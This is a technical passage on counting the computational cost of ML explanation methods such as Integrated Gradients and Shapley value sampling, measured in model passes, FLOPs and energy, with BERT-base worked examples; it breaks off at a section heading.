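# Measuring the cost of explanation methods in model passes, floating-point operations and energy

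## What an explanation method computes and what its cost consists of

An explanation method, or explainer, takes a trained model and one of its outputs and returns an account of what produced that output, usually a list of scores. A feature attribution gives one score to each input feature, such as a word in a text or a pixel in an image. Other explainers score the model's internal components or its training examples. Producing the scores takes extra computation, often many times as much as producing the output.

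Most of that extra work is running the model. In a forward pass, the model runs from input to output, and each layer computes a set of numbers, its activations, from the layer before. A backward pass starts from the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer to compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input, a weight or an activation changed slightly. The backward pass needs activations stored during the forward pass, so it requires a forward pass first (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022, *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*). Training uses the gradients for the weights, while gradient-based explainers mostly use those for the input. "Model pass" below means a pass in either direction.

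The recurring example from here on is a developer who has trained BERT-base to sort film reviews into positive and negative. BERT-base is the smaller of the two original versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The model has just classified a review of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), the longest input it accepts, in one forward pass. The developer now wants a score for every token and tries two explainers, Integrated Gradients with 20 steps and Shapley value sampling with 20 permutations. *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller, 2021) counts 40 passes for the first and 10,240 for the second, both of which follow from the formulas.

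### Integrated Gradients

The simplest gradient method scores each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that this can fail, using a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input a score of zero, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

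Their remedy is to collect gradients along the whole way from a baseline $\bar{x}$ to the input $x$. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information, for instance a black image. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For a deep network the software replaces the integral with an average over $s$ evenly spaced points $z_1, \ldots, z_s$, where $z_k$ lies a fraction $k/s$ of the way from the baseline to the input:

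$$\phi_i(x) \approx (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \cdot \frac{1}{s} \sum_{k=1}^{s} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z_k)$$

Every term in the sum is a gradient at a different blend of baseline and input. To get it, the model has to run forward on that blend and then backward, so 20 steps cost 20 forward and 20 backward passes. The number of features does not enter the count, because one backward pass delivers the gradients for all 512 tokens together. (Nobody can blend two words, so the blending happens among embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Schwarzenberg and colleagues then add up the scores within each token's vector.)

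The number of steps needed for an accurate score depends on the network. In the one-input network, with a baseline of 0, an input of 2 and the slope at the kink taken as zero, 20 steps give a score of 0.9 and 40 steps give 0.95, while the exact answer is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear.

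### Shapley value sampling

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Here the members are the features, and the winnings $v(S)$ are the model's output when it sees only the features in the set $S$. With $n$ features in a full set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right)$$

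The formula adds feature $i$ to every possible set of the other features and takes a weighted average of the changes in output. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses the expression "1 OR 1" to show why one set is not enough. Hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so a method that hides one feature at a time assigns no importance to either. But if both values are unknown, the chance of a 1 is 3/4. The Shapley value splits the missing quarter evenly, giving each input 1/8.

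Visiting every set is infeasible for a long text. The exact calculation needs $2^n$ model evaluations, according to *Shapley Value Sampling*, a documentation page for the open-source explanation library Captum. For 512 tokens, that number has 155 digits. An efficient exact method that works for every model is unlikely to exist, because the problem is NP-hard in general, as *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes.

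The usual way out is to sample, an approach that Castro, Gómez and Tejada worked out for cooperative games in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). It rests on a second way of writing the same quantity: line up the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and average each feature's effect over all orders. With $s$ random orders $O_1, \ldots, O_s$, and $\mathrm{Pre}^i(O)$ for the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $O$, the estimate is

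$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{s} \sum_{k=1}^{s} \left( v(\mathrm{Pre}^i(O_k) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}^i(O_k)) \right)$$

For the film review, the software starts from a text made only of padding tokens. It shuffles the 512 positions, puts the real tokens back one by one in the shuffled order, runs the model after each, and credits the change in output to the token just restored. This takes 512 forward passes for one permutation and 10,240 for 20, with no backward passes. The number of passes grows with the length of the input, unlike with Integrated Gradients. With 20 permutations, Schwarzenberg and colleagues needed 380 passes to explain one short pair of sentences and 700 for a longer pair.

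Even this count depends on the implementation. The algorithm of Štrumbelj and Kononenko draws a new order for each feature and each sample and calls the model twice each time, which would come to 20,480 passes for the review. Captum's code keeps each result and reuses it for the next difference, so it makes 10,240 evaluations plus one for the text that is all padding. It can also send several partly restored texts through the model in one call, but the model still does the arithmetic for each text, so a batch of eight counts here as eight passes.

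Twenty permutations give a rough estimate. The number of samples needed for a feature grows with the variance of its effect and with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that, in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature would keep 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values. On their small data sets, about a thousand gave a reasonably low error.

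### Explaining internal components

Two other procedures score parts of the network instead of parts of the input. In activation patching, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes it, a researcher saves the activations from a run on one prompt, substitutes some of them into a run on a second prompt, and looks at how the output changes. Each location tested needs its own patched forward pass, so *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) saved computation by patching only every fifth layer and the second-to-last.

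*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses attribution patching, which replaces the patched runs with an estimate from a Taylor expansion. The estimate is the difference between the saved and the current activation, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to the current activation. One backward pass gives the gradients for all locations, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of locations.

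### One-off work, work per explanation and checking

The 40 and the 10,240 are the work for one explanation, which the developer has to repeat for each new review. Some work is done only once, beforehand. Integrated Gradients needs little of it, since someone only has to choose a baseline and confirm that the model gives it a near-neutral score. For an amortised explainer, a model trained to predict another explainer's scores, this initial work can make up most of the total. Schwarzenberg and colleagues trained several, which they call Empirical Explainers. To get training data, they had to run the original, more compute-intensive explainer on thousands of texts before their own could produce explanations in a single pass.

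Checking whether an explanation is good also takes compute. When computed exactly, Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with this difference and to add steps if they disagree. The last of the 20 steps falls on the input itself, so that output is already computed and the test needs only one more forward pass, for the baseline. If the test fails, doubling the steps to 40 brings the total to 81 passes when the program reuses the old gradients, or 121 when it starts again.

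The same test cannot detect poor scores from Shapley sampling as Captum implements it, because the changes in output within each permutation always add up to the full difference. The spread of a token's 20 changes is more informative and needs no extra passes.

Neither test shows that the scores describe the model well. To check that, researchers often remove the highest-scoring features and see whether the output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust such tests because the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. These tests also add computation. Removing the review's tokens one after another, with a forward pass each time, takes 512 passes, nearly 13 times the 40 that the Integrated Gradients explanation took.

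### Passes, FLOPs, joules and seconds

A count of passes records how often the model ran. It contains no information about how much work a run involves.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations a chip performs per second. A chip that sustains 10 trillion FLOP/s finishes a job of 1 trillion FLOPs in a tenth of a second. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that FLOPs have no formal, universal definition, and some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation.

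The joule measures energy: one watt of power for one second. Energy per explanation is power added up over the time that the explanation takes,

$$E = \int_0^T P(t)\, dt$$

so a graphics processor (GPU) that draws a steady 200 watts for 3 seconds uses 600 joules. The figure means little without its measurement boundary, the hardware whose energy it includes. The GPU alone will give a smaller number than the whole computer, and the computer a smaller one than its share of a data centre.

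Wall-clock time is elapsed time on a stated machine. It can be measured as latency, the wait for one result, or as throughput, the number of results per second, and the two can give very different impressions of speed. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, give the example of a machine that processes a batch of 100 examples in one second, which has a throughput of 100 examples per second but a latency of one second. They also criticize researchers for assuming that the common measures of cost are correlated and reporting only a few of them, since changing the measure can reverse the ranking of two models.

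### Scoring accuracy and cost together

The choice of unit matters most when a cheap explainer is also less accurate, because someone then has to decide how much accuracy the saving is worth. Schwarzenberg and colleagues put that decision into a formula. Let $E(x)$ be the scores that an expensive explainer gives for input $x$, and $e(x)$ the scores from a cheaper approximation. $D$ measures how far apart they are, from 0 for identical scores up to 1, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the cost of computing them. The best approximation is the one with the lowest average, over a data set $X$, of

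$$\alpha\, D(E(x), e(x)) + \beta\, \frac{\lVert e(x) \rVert}{\lVert E(x) \rVert}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent how much the user cares about accuracy and about cost. With $\alpha = 1$, cost is irrelevant and no method can improve on the original explainer. The formula does not specify a unit of cost, and Schwarzenberg and colleagues list floating-point operations, energy and model passes as possibilities. They trained for accuracy and kept the cost down by design, rather than minimising the expression directly.

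An invented example shows the effect of leaving the unit of cost unspecified. The original explainer makes ten passes through a model. An approximation makes one pass through a different model that needs twice as many operations per pass, and its scores differ from the original's by $D = 0.3$. The original processes its ten inputs as one batch, which keeps the GPU busy, while the approximation processes a single input and leaves much of the GPU idle but still drawing power. Accuracy and cost have equal weight, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$.

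| Unit of cost | Original | Approximation | Cost ratio | Score of the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| FLOPs (billions) | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Energy (joules) | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The original, compared with itself, has $D = 0$ and a cost ratio of 1, so it scores 0.50 in every unit. Since lower scores are better, the approximation is preferable when cost is measured in passes or FLOPs, but the original is preferable when it is measured in energy. With equal weights, the approximation scores better only if its cost ratio is below $1 - D$, which is 0.7 here, and its energy ratio is higher than that.

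The formula has two limitations, whichever unit is used. $D$ measures agreement with the expensive explainer, so a close copy of a bad explanation scores well. The cost term counts only the computation for each explanation, so the score doesn't include the computation used to train the approximation.

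## The case for counting model passes

The developer with the film review could work out both pass counts, 40 for Integrated Gradients and 10,240 for Shapley value sampling, before running either explainer. The counts depend only on the number of steps, permutations and tokens, so anyone who finds those numbers in a paper can repeat the calculation. A running time is much harder to check, because the reader needs the same machine and software and may still get a different result.

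Schwarzenberg and colleagues compare explainers by passes for this reason, calling the number "largely invariant of available hardware and implementation details". Their own timings are hard to compare because the original explainers processed texts one at a time, owing to memory problems and implementation details, while the Empirical Explainers processed them in batches. The originals took between about 2¼ and 48 hours to explain the test sets, and the Empirical Explainers took between 2 and just over 7 minutes. Batching accounts for some of that gap, but the timings don't show how much. Schwarzenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they could not arrange a fair comparison, though they expect the Empirical Explainers would still be faster in one. Batching does not change the pass counts. For a text of 100 tokens, Shapley sampling with 20 permutations needs 2,000 passes and its Empirical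 Explainer needs one.

Some implementation choices do change the pass count. One is whether the code reuses results, which accounts for the factor of two between Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm and Captum's. Another is what counts as a feature. Schwarzenberg and colleagues treated all the special tokens in a text, including padding, as a single feature, so explaining one pair of sentences took 380 passes (19 features times 20 permutations). They had padded the inputs for that model to 130 tokens, so treating every position as a separate feature would have taken 2,600 passes. Pass counts can be compared across machines, but they need to be reported with these settings.

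People who cannot see inside a model can also count passes. Someone who uses a classifier through a web interface can send it a text and read the scores it returns, but cannot run a backward pass or attach a power meter to the provider's servers. They can count their queries, and each query to a classifier is one forward pass. (A chatbot is different, since a language model runs once for every token it generates.) Such a user has to choose among explainers that need only forward passes, and the number of queries is what matters to them, because the provider may charge for queries or limit how many they can send per day.

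### Pass counts for common explainers

The table below shows the same calculation for eleven methods, where $n$ is the number of features, $s$ the number of steps or permutations, $m$ the number of altered copies of the input, and $c$ the number of internal components. The last column is for the 512-token review. It assumes 20 steps or permutations, with illustrative values of 20 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 1,000 masked copies for LIME and KernelSHAP. For the two patching methods, the components are BERT-base's 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens.

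| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1 | 1 (modified) | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | $s$ | $s$ | 40 |
| SmoothGrad | $m$ | $m$ | 40 |
| Leave-one-out occlusion | $n + 1$ | 0 | 513 |
| LIME | $m$ | 0 | 1,000 |
| KernelSHAP | $m + 2$ | 0 | 1,002 |
| Shapley value sampling | $sn + 1$ | 0 | 10,241 |
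| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 0 | about $1.3 \times 10^{154}$ |
| Activation patching | $c + 2$ | 0 | 146 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 3 |

(The total for Shapley sampling includes the one pass for the all-padding text.)

Layer-wise relevance propagation is nearly as cheap as a plain gradient because it also needs only one trip back through the network. It starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides those shares again, until it reaches the input. In the simplest version, neuron $j$ receives

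$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

where $a_j$ is its activation, $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $R_k$ the share that neuron $k$ already holds. If neuron $k$ holds 8 units and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, they receive 6 and 2. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, put the cost at roughly a single forward and backward pass, and they recommend the method for producing many explanations of large networks. For Integrated Gradients, they give 10 to 100 evaluations as typical.

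SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added, so it needs one gradient computation per copy. Occlusion hides one token at a time and compares each output with the original output. LIME hides random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. KernelSHAP works the same way but chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. Its two extra passes are for the complete text and the empty one.

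KernelSHAP can take many more passes than the table lists. The table's figure is for replacing each hidden token with padding. If the developer instead fills the gaps with words from 100 other reviews and averages the outputs, each masked copy becomes 100 texts, so 1,000 masks take about 100,000 passes.

Activation patching needs a second version of the review, perhaps with one word changed. Its 146 passes consist of an unpatched run on each version and a patched run for each of the 144 heads. The number of passes therefore grows linearly with the number of heads, and Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that this growth quickly makes the method require too much compute for large language models. Attribution patching keeps the two unpatched runs but replaces the other 144 with a single backward pass.

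Formulas like these are useful for planning. Exact Shapley values can take fewer passes than sampling when there are few enough features, though *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls them intractable for all but a very small number. If the developer is content with one score per sentence and the review has seven sentences, the exact calculation takes 128 passes and sampling with 20 permutations takes 141. With eight sentences, the exact calculation takes 256 and sampling takes 161. Zhang and Wang used a similar calculation to rule out applying Integrated Gradients to each attention head separately. For each prompt, this takes one backward pass per step per head. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has 1,024 heads, so ten steps come to 10,240 backward passes per prompt. They estimated about 25 days of GPU time per task for models of this size and left the method out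 of those tests.

Published counts follow different conventions. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 forward passes to every explainer with a controllable budget, including LIME, SHAP and RISE, another random-masking method. It lists Integrated Gradients at one forward pass, but by this report's count even a single step of that method takes two passes.

Zhang and Wang count only backward passes. They propose correcting attribution patching by adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, in several small steps if necessary. On their hardest test case, the correction used 10 backward passes and had an error 0.44 percentage points lower than Integrated Gradients with 35, which they describe as a 3.5-fold saving. But each of the correction's five steps takes one forward and two backward passes, while each of the 35 steps of Integrated Gradients takes one of each. The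 full counts are therefore 15 and 70, a ratio of almost 4.7. Counting only backward passes understates the saving here, and readers can work this out only because Zhang and Wang report the number of steps.

### When explanations overtake training

The best-known argument from pass counts compares explaining a model with training it. Schwarzenberg and colleagues take a classifier trained on 100,000 examples for 10 epochs, that is, ten times through the data. Each example needs a forward and a backward pass in each epoch, so training takes

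$$100{,}000 \times 10 \times 2 = 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ passes}$$

An explainer that uses $e$ passes per explanation matches the total for training after $2{,}000{,}000 / e$ explanations. Integrated Gradients, at 40 passes per explanation, reaches that total after 50,000 explanations, and Shapley sampling, at 10,240, exceeds it on the 196th. A film site that explains 1,000 classifications a day would take 50 days to use one training run's worth of passes with Integrated Gradients, but would use about five training runs' worth each day with Shapley sampling.

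Schwarzenberg and colleagues extend the comparison to the predictions that the model makes in use. They think it plausible that some systems will have to explain every output, and they mention the hint of a "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. With one explanation for each of $N$ predictions, the explanations cost more than training and prediction together when

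$$eN > 2{,}000{,}000 + N, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N > \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{e - 1}$$

The tipping point comes at the 51,283rd explanation for Integrated Gradients and at the 196th for Shapley sampling. Any explainer that needs more than one additional pass has a tipping point. If $e = 1$, there is none, because each explanation then takes exactly as much computation as the prediction it explains, setting aside the computation used to train the explainer if it is amortised.

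The point at which explanations take more passes than training depends on the number of steps and on which training runs are counted. With 300 steps, the top of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues usually found sufficient, Integrated Gradients takes 600 passes and overtakes training at the 3,334th explanation. The 2 million training passes cover a single run. For a model like BERT, they leave out the original training at Google and any runs that the developer discarded. If those were included, Integrated Gradients would overtake training later.

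Schwarzenberg and colleagues also describe the tipping point as one of energy. That follows from the pass counts only if a training pass uses about as much energy as an explanation pass. Converting both to forward-equivalents, as the next section does, changes the numbers. With Shapley sampling, though, even if each training pass used ten times as much energy as an explanation pass, the explanations would still overtake training in total energy before the 2,000th explanation.

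### Evaluation budgets for Shapley values

Counting model evaluations is standard practice in research on estimating Shapley values. An evaluation computes the output $v(S)$ for one set of features $S$, called a coalition. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) describes the vast majority of estimators as working in two stages. They evaluate $v$ on some of the coalitions, then estimate the scores from the results by averaging or by fitting a simpler model.

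All the estimators in a comparison call the same $v$. If two of them get the same number of evaluations, any difference in error comes from which coalitions they picked and how well they used the results, regardless of the computer or the programmer's skill. The comparison also applies to other uses of Shapley values. For the film review, an evaluation is one forward pass, but *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) lists applications in which it means retraining a model or repeating an entire search for good training settings. In all of them, halving the number of evaluations halves the computation they require.

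Counting evaluations can also change which estimator looks best. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares KernelSHAP with a permutation method on a problem with ten features, using paired samples for both. For the same number of samples, the permutation method's estimates vary much less. But each of its paired samples takes 20 evaluations, two per feature, while each of KernelSHAP's takes two in total. When evaluations account for most of the computation, the paper favors KernelSHAP instead. For the 512-token review, a single paired sample of the permutation method would take 1,024 evaluations.

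*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) includes a typical benchmark, which compares estimators by their relative mean squared error at a given budget of evaluations. The do-Shapley value is a causal version of the Shapley value, in which $v(S)$ is the expected outcome when someone intervenes to set the variables in $S$. The causal graph makes many coalitions equivalent, and the paper sets the budget as a fraction of the number of equivalence classes. LeverageSHAP fits a linear model to the evaluations, and RegressionMSR fits decision trees. The versions with "do" in their names also use the causal graph to recognise equivalent coalitions.

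| Estimator | Mean error, budget 0.25 | Median error, budget 0.25 | Mean error, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeverageSHAP | 0.15 | 0.0082 | 0.058 |
| doLeverageSHAP | 0.12 | 0.0098 | 0.068 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.35 | 0.0079 | 0.14 |
| doRegressionMSR | 0.060 | 0.00038 | 0.025 |

At the smaller budget, the graph cuts the mean error of RegressionMSR to about a sixth and the median to about a twentieth. LeverageSHAP improves little, and at the larger budget its mean error is slightly higher with the graph. The means are far above the medians, so a few difficult cases probably account for most of the average error. doRegressionMSR seems to make the best use of its evaluations, but it is less clear that it takes the least computation overall. The "do" versions consistently took longer to run than the plain ones because they also search the graph, and the budget does not include that time.

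### What a pass count assumes

A pass count is a good measure of computation only if running the model makes up nearly all of the work. It can be a poor measure for ShaplEIG, an estimator that Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues introduced. ShaplEIG chooses coalitions one at a time, whereas other estimators decide in advance how to draw them. It uses a statistical model of $v$ that gives a prediction and its uncertainty for every coalition. After each evaluation, it refits the statistical model and picks the coalition expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. On problems with 8 to 101 features or other players, ShaplEIG gave more accurate scores than rival estimators when only a small number of evaluations was allowed. However, the refitting and choosing can take hours or even days, and the number of evaluations doesn't include that time.

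The total time for $T$ evaluations is

$$t_{\text{total}} = t_{\text{overhead}} + T\, t_{\text{evaluation}}$$

Suppose a simple estimator needs 2,000 evaluations and has no overhead, while an adaptive one needs 1,000 and has 60 seconds of overhead. The adaptive estimator always uses half as many evaluations, but which one finishes first depends on the speed of the model. If each evaluation takes 5 milliseconds, the simple estimator finishes in 10 seconds and the adaptive one in 65. If each takes half a second, they finish in 1,000 and 560 seconds. They take the same time at 60 milliseconds per evaluation.

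In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues set out to lower that threshold with a new version of ShaplEIG that reduces its overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. They compared it with non-adaptive estimators at equal total time, overhead included. The new version had a lower average error even when an evaluation took only a tenth of a second, provided a budget of several thousand evaluations was enough. For a fast classifier, the non-adaptive estimators may well remain the better choice.

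Some methods also do work outside the explained model to prepare its inputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, replace the straight line of Integrated Gradients with a path produced by a separate generative network. With 50 steps, both methods compute 50 gradients of the explained model, so the count of passes through that model is the same for both. This count leaves out the generative network, which the new method first runs back from the input to find a baseline and then forward to trace the path. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of evaluations this takes depends on the numerical solver.

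Counting passes also relies on the assumption that each pass uses about the same resources, which is sometimes a fair approximation. Zhang and Wang expected the one-step version of their correction, with one forward and two backward passes, to take about three times as long as a single backward pass. They measured 2.8 times on a language model with 410 million parameters. The assumption is less safe when explainers use the hardware differently, since batching and caching can make some passes use far fewer resources than others.

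Counting passes doesn't work as a measure of computation when the models differ in size. Schwarzenberg and colleagues write that "the smaller the model, the greener the explanation" and therefore recommend compressing models. Replacing BERT-base with a version half as deep would save roughly half the computation in every explanation, yet Integrated Gradients would still take 40 passes. They specify that an Empirical Explainer's single pass runs through a model of similar size to the classifier. Without that condition, comparing one pass with 40 would mean little, because one pass through a network 40 times as large could take as much computation as all 40 passes.

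## The case for counting floating-point operations

Counting arithmetic operations instead of passes makes models of different sizes comparable. One forward pass on the 512-token review takes about 97 billion floating-point operations (97 GFLOPs) in BERT-base and about 335 GFLOPs in BERT-large. Explaining the result with Integrated Gradients therefore takes about three and a half times as many operations in BERT-large, although the number of passes is the same.

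Counting floating-point operations also puts forward and backward passes on one scale and includes the explainer's work outside the model, such as running a second network or fitting a statistical model to the outputs. The developer can still work out the total on paper, without a particular machine, from the shape of the network and the explainer's settings.

*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known call for researchers to report operation counts. The computation used for the largest training runs had grown an estimated 300,000-fold in six years, while most research aimed only at accuracy. In a sample of 60 conference papers, better accuracy was the main claimed contribution of 75% to 90%, depending on the conference. Schwartz and colleagues wanted papers to report efficiency as well, using a measure that would stay the same across laboratories, years and machines.

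That requirement ruled out most of the candidates. Carbon emissions depend on the local electricity supply, and electricity use and running time depend on the hardware. The number of parameters depends on none of these, but it is a poor measure of the computation done. BERT-base has the same number of parameters whether it processes 128 tokens or 512, yet the longer text takes more than four times as many operations.

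Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of their choice. Operation counts ignore memory use and, like pass counts, they depend on the implementation, since two programs for the same model can do different amounts of work. They also argue that operations correlate strongly with running time, which is less reliable on GPUs. (The term "Green AI" has since widened. A review that is also called *Green AI* (2025) applies it to a system's whole life cycle, including its carbon emissions and water use.)

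### What counts as one operation

Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021), in *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations*, build their counts from the dot product of two lists of $n$ numbers, which takes $n$ multiplications and $n - 1$ additions. Multiplying an $a \times b$ matrix by a $b \times c$ matrix means computing $ac$ dot products of length $b$, so it takes about $2abc$ FLOPs. Matrix products account for nearly all the arithmetic in transformers such as BERT.

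Some papers leave out the 2 in that formula because, as Asperti and colleagues explain, modern processors can perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. Leaving it out halves every figure. Other papers, including *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), keep the 2. The pair is more safely called a multiply-accumulate, which always counts as two FLOPs in this report.

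Counting tools differ in the same way. Meta's fvcore library counts a multiply-accumulate as one "flop", while the built-in counter in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning framework, counts two. For one forward pass on the review, fvcore's convention gives about 48 billion flops and PyTorch's gives about 97 billion. The difference cancels out if the developer measures both explainers with the same tool. If the two figures come from papers that use different conventions, one explainer can appear to need half as much computation as the other when both need the same amount.

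Tools can also miss operations. fvcore does not count operations in custom GPU code, so *Vision-LSTM* (2024) replaced such code in a rival model with an ordinary PyTorch version before counting the model's FLOPs.

### The operations in a forward pass

BERT-base represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers and sends the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer first multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The attention step then compares every query with every key and uses the results to mix the values, which moves information between tokens. Each resulting vector is multiplied by one more weight matrix, and a feed-forward network then widens it to 3,072 numbers and narrows it back to 768.

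With $t$ tokens and vectors of width $d$, the rule for matrix products gives these counts:

| Step | FLOPs per layer | All 12 layers, 512 tokens (GFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | $6td^2$ | 22 |
| Comparing queries with keys | $2t^2d$ | 5 |
| Mixing the values | $2t^2d$ | 5 |
| Output matrix | $2td^2$ | 7 |
| Feed-forward network | $16td^2$ | 58 |
| Total | $24td^2 + 4t^2d$ | 97 |

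Three of the five steps multiply tokens by weights, and there is a shortcut for them. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with $P$ weights needs $2P$ FLOPs per token, as *CWM* (2025) derives for a single linear layer. For a model with $\ell$ layers, the whole forward pass takes

$$F \approx 2Pt + 4\ell t^2 d$$

The layers of BERT-base contain about 85 million weights. For an input of 512 tokens, the first term is therefore $2 \times 85 \text{ million} \times 512$, or 87 GFLOPs, and the second, for attention, is 9.7 GFLOPs. Attention makes up a tenth of the total at this length but grows with the square of the number of tokens. In a model of the same shape that accepted longer texts, it would equal the first term at 4,608 tokens.

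$P$ is smaller than the 110 million parameters usually quoted for BERT-base because it leaves out the embedding tables, from which the model only looks up vectors. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which made the $2P$ rule popular, leaves them out too. Using 110 million would give 113 GFLOPs before counting attention. The formula in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language* (2023) treats the lookup as a matrix multiplication, which would add 24 GFLOPs for the review, even though fetching a row from a table involves no arithmetic. Its formula for the softmax, the function that turns the comparisons between tokens into weights, would add only 0.1 GFLOPs.

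Published formulas also differ on attention. The one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* has an attention term half as large, which would put the review at 92 GFLOPs, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) mentions two later papers that give double its figure. Both values can be right, because language models that generate text from left to right compare each token only with earlier ones, which is about half of all the pairs. BERT uses every pair, so the larger term is correct for the film review.

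In some recent language models, each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. For these models, $P$ should include only the weights that the token uses, as in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, because the total number of parameters can greatly overstate the computation.

### The weight of a backward pass

In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input $X$ by its weights $W$ to get $Y = XW$. The backward pass starts from $G$, the gradient of the output with respect to $Y$, and can compute two things from it:

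$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X} = G W^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial W} = X^\top G$$

In a full backward pass, each layer computes one gradient for its input and one for its weights. Each gradient requires a matrix product of the same size as the one in the forward pass, so a full backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. Training needs both gradients, but Integrated Gradients uses only the gradient for the input, so the program can skip the weight gradients in every layer. The backward pass then takes about as many operations as a forward pass.

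Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, count the two halves separately. They wanted to schedule them at different times, so that GPUs sharing the training of a large model would spend less time waiting for one another. Their formulas give the following for the review:

| Computation | FLOPs per layer | All 12 layers (GFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | $24td^2 + 4t^2d$ | 97 |
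| Gradients for the input | $24td^2 + 8t^2d$ | 106 |
| Gradients for the weights | $24td^2$ | 87 |

Computing input gradients takes slightly more floating-point operations than a forward pass because of attention. Queries, keys and values all depend on the input, so the program has to compute gradients for both factors in each attention product. An input-only backward pass through BERT-base takes 1.1 times as many operations as a forward pass.

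Some software adds a little computation to the backward pass by discarding attention results during the forward pass to save memory and recomputing them later. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) counts the backward pass of such an attention step as 2.5 times the forward step instead of twice. For the review, that would bring the input-only backward pass to 111 GFLOPs. Freezing a model's weights does not reduce the work of computing input gradients. The training method in *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) updates only part of the network on each machine, which reduces the work on weight gradients, but the input gradients still have to pass through the whole network.

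Gradients take relatively little computation in general, not just in transformers. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that computing a function together with all its partial derivatives takes at most three times as many multiplications and divisions as computing the function alone, not counting multiplications by constants. Counting additions as well changes the factor somewhat, but it stays a small constant however many inputs the function has. The theorem covers functions built from the four arithmetic operations, and the same reasoning extends to the exponentials and other smooth functions in a neural network.

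The review enters the first layer as 512 vectors of 768 numbers, or 393,216 numbers. Estimating the derivatives by changing one number at a time would take 393,217 forward passes. The backward pass produces all the derivatives with little more computation than a single forward pass.

### The film review in FLOPs

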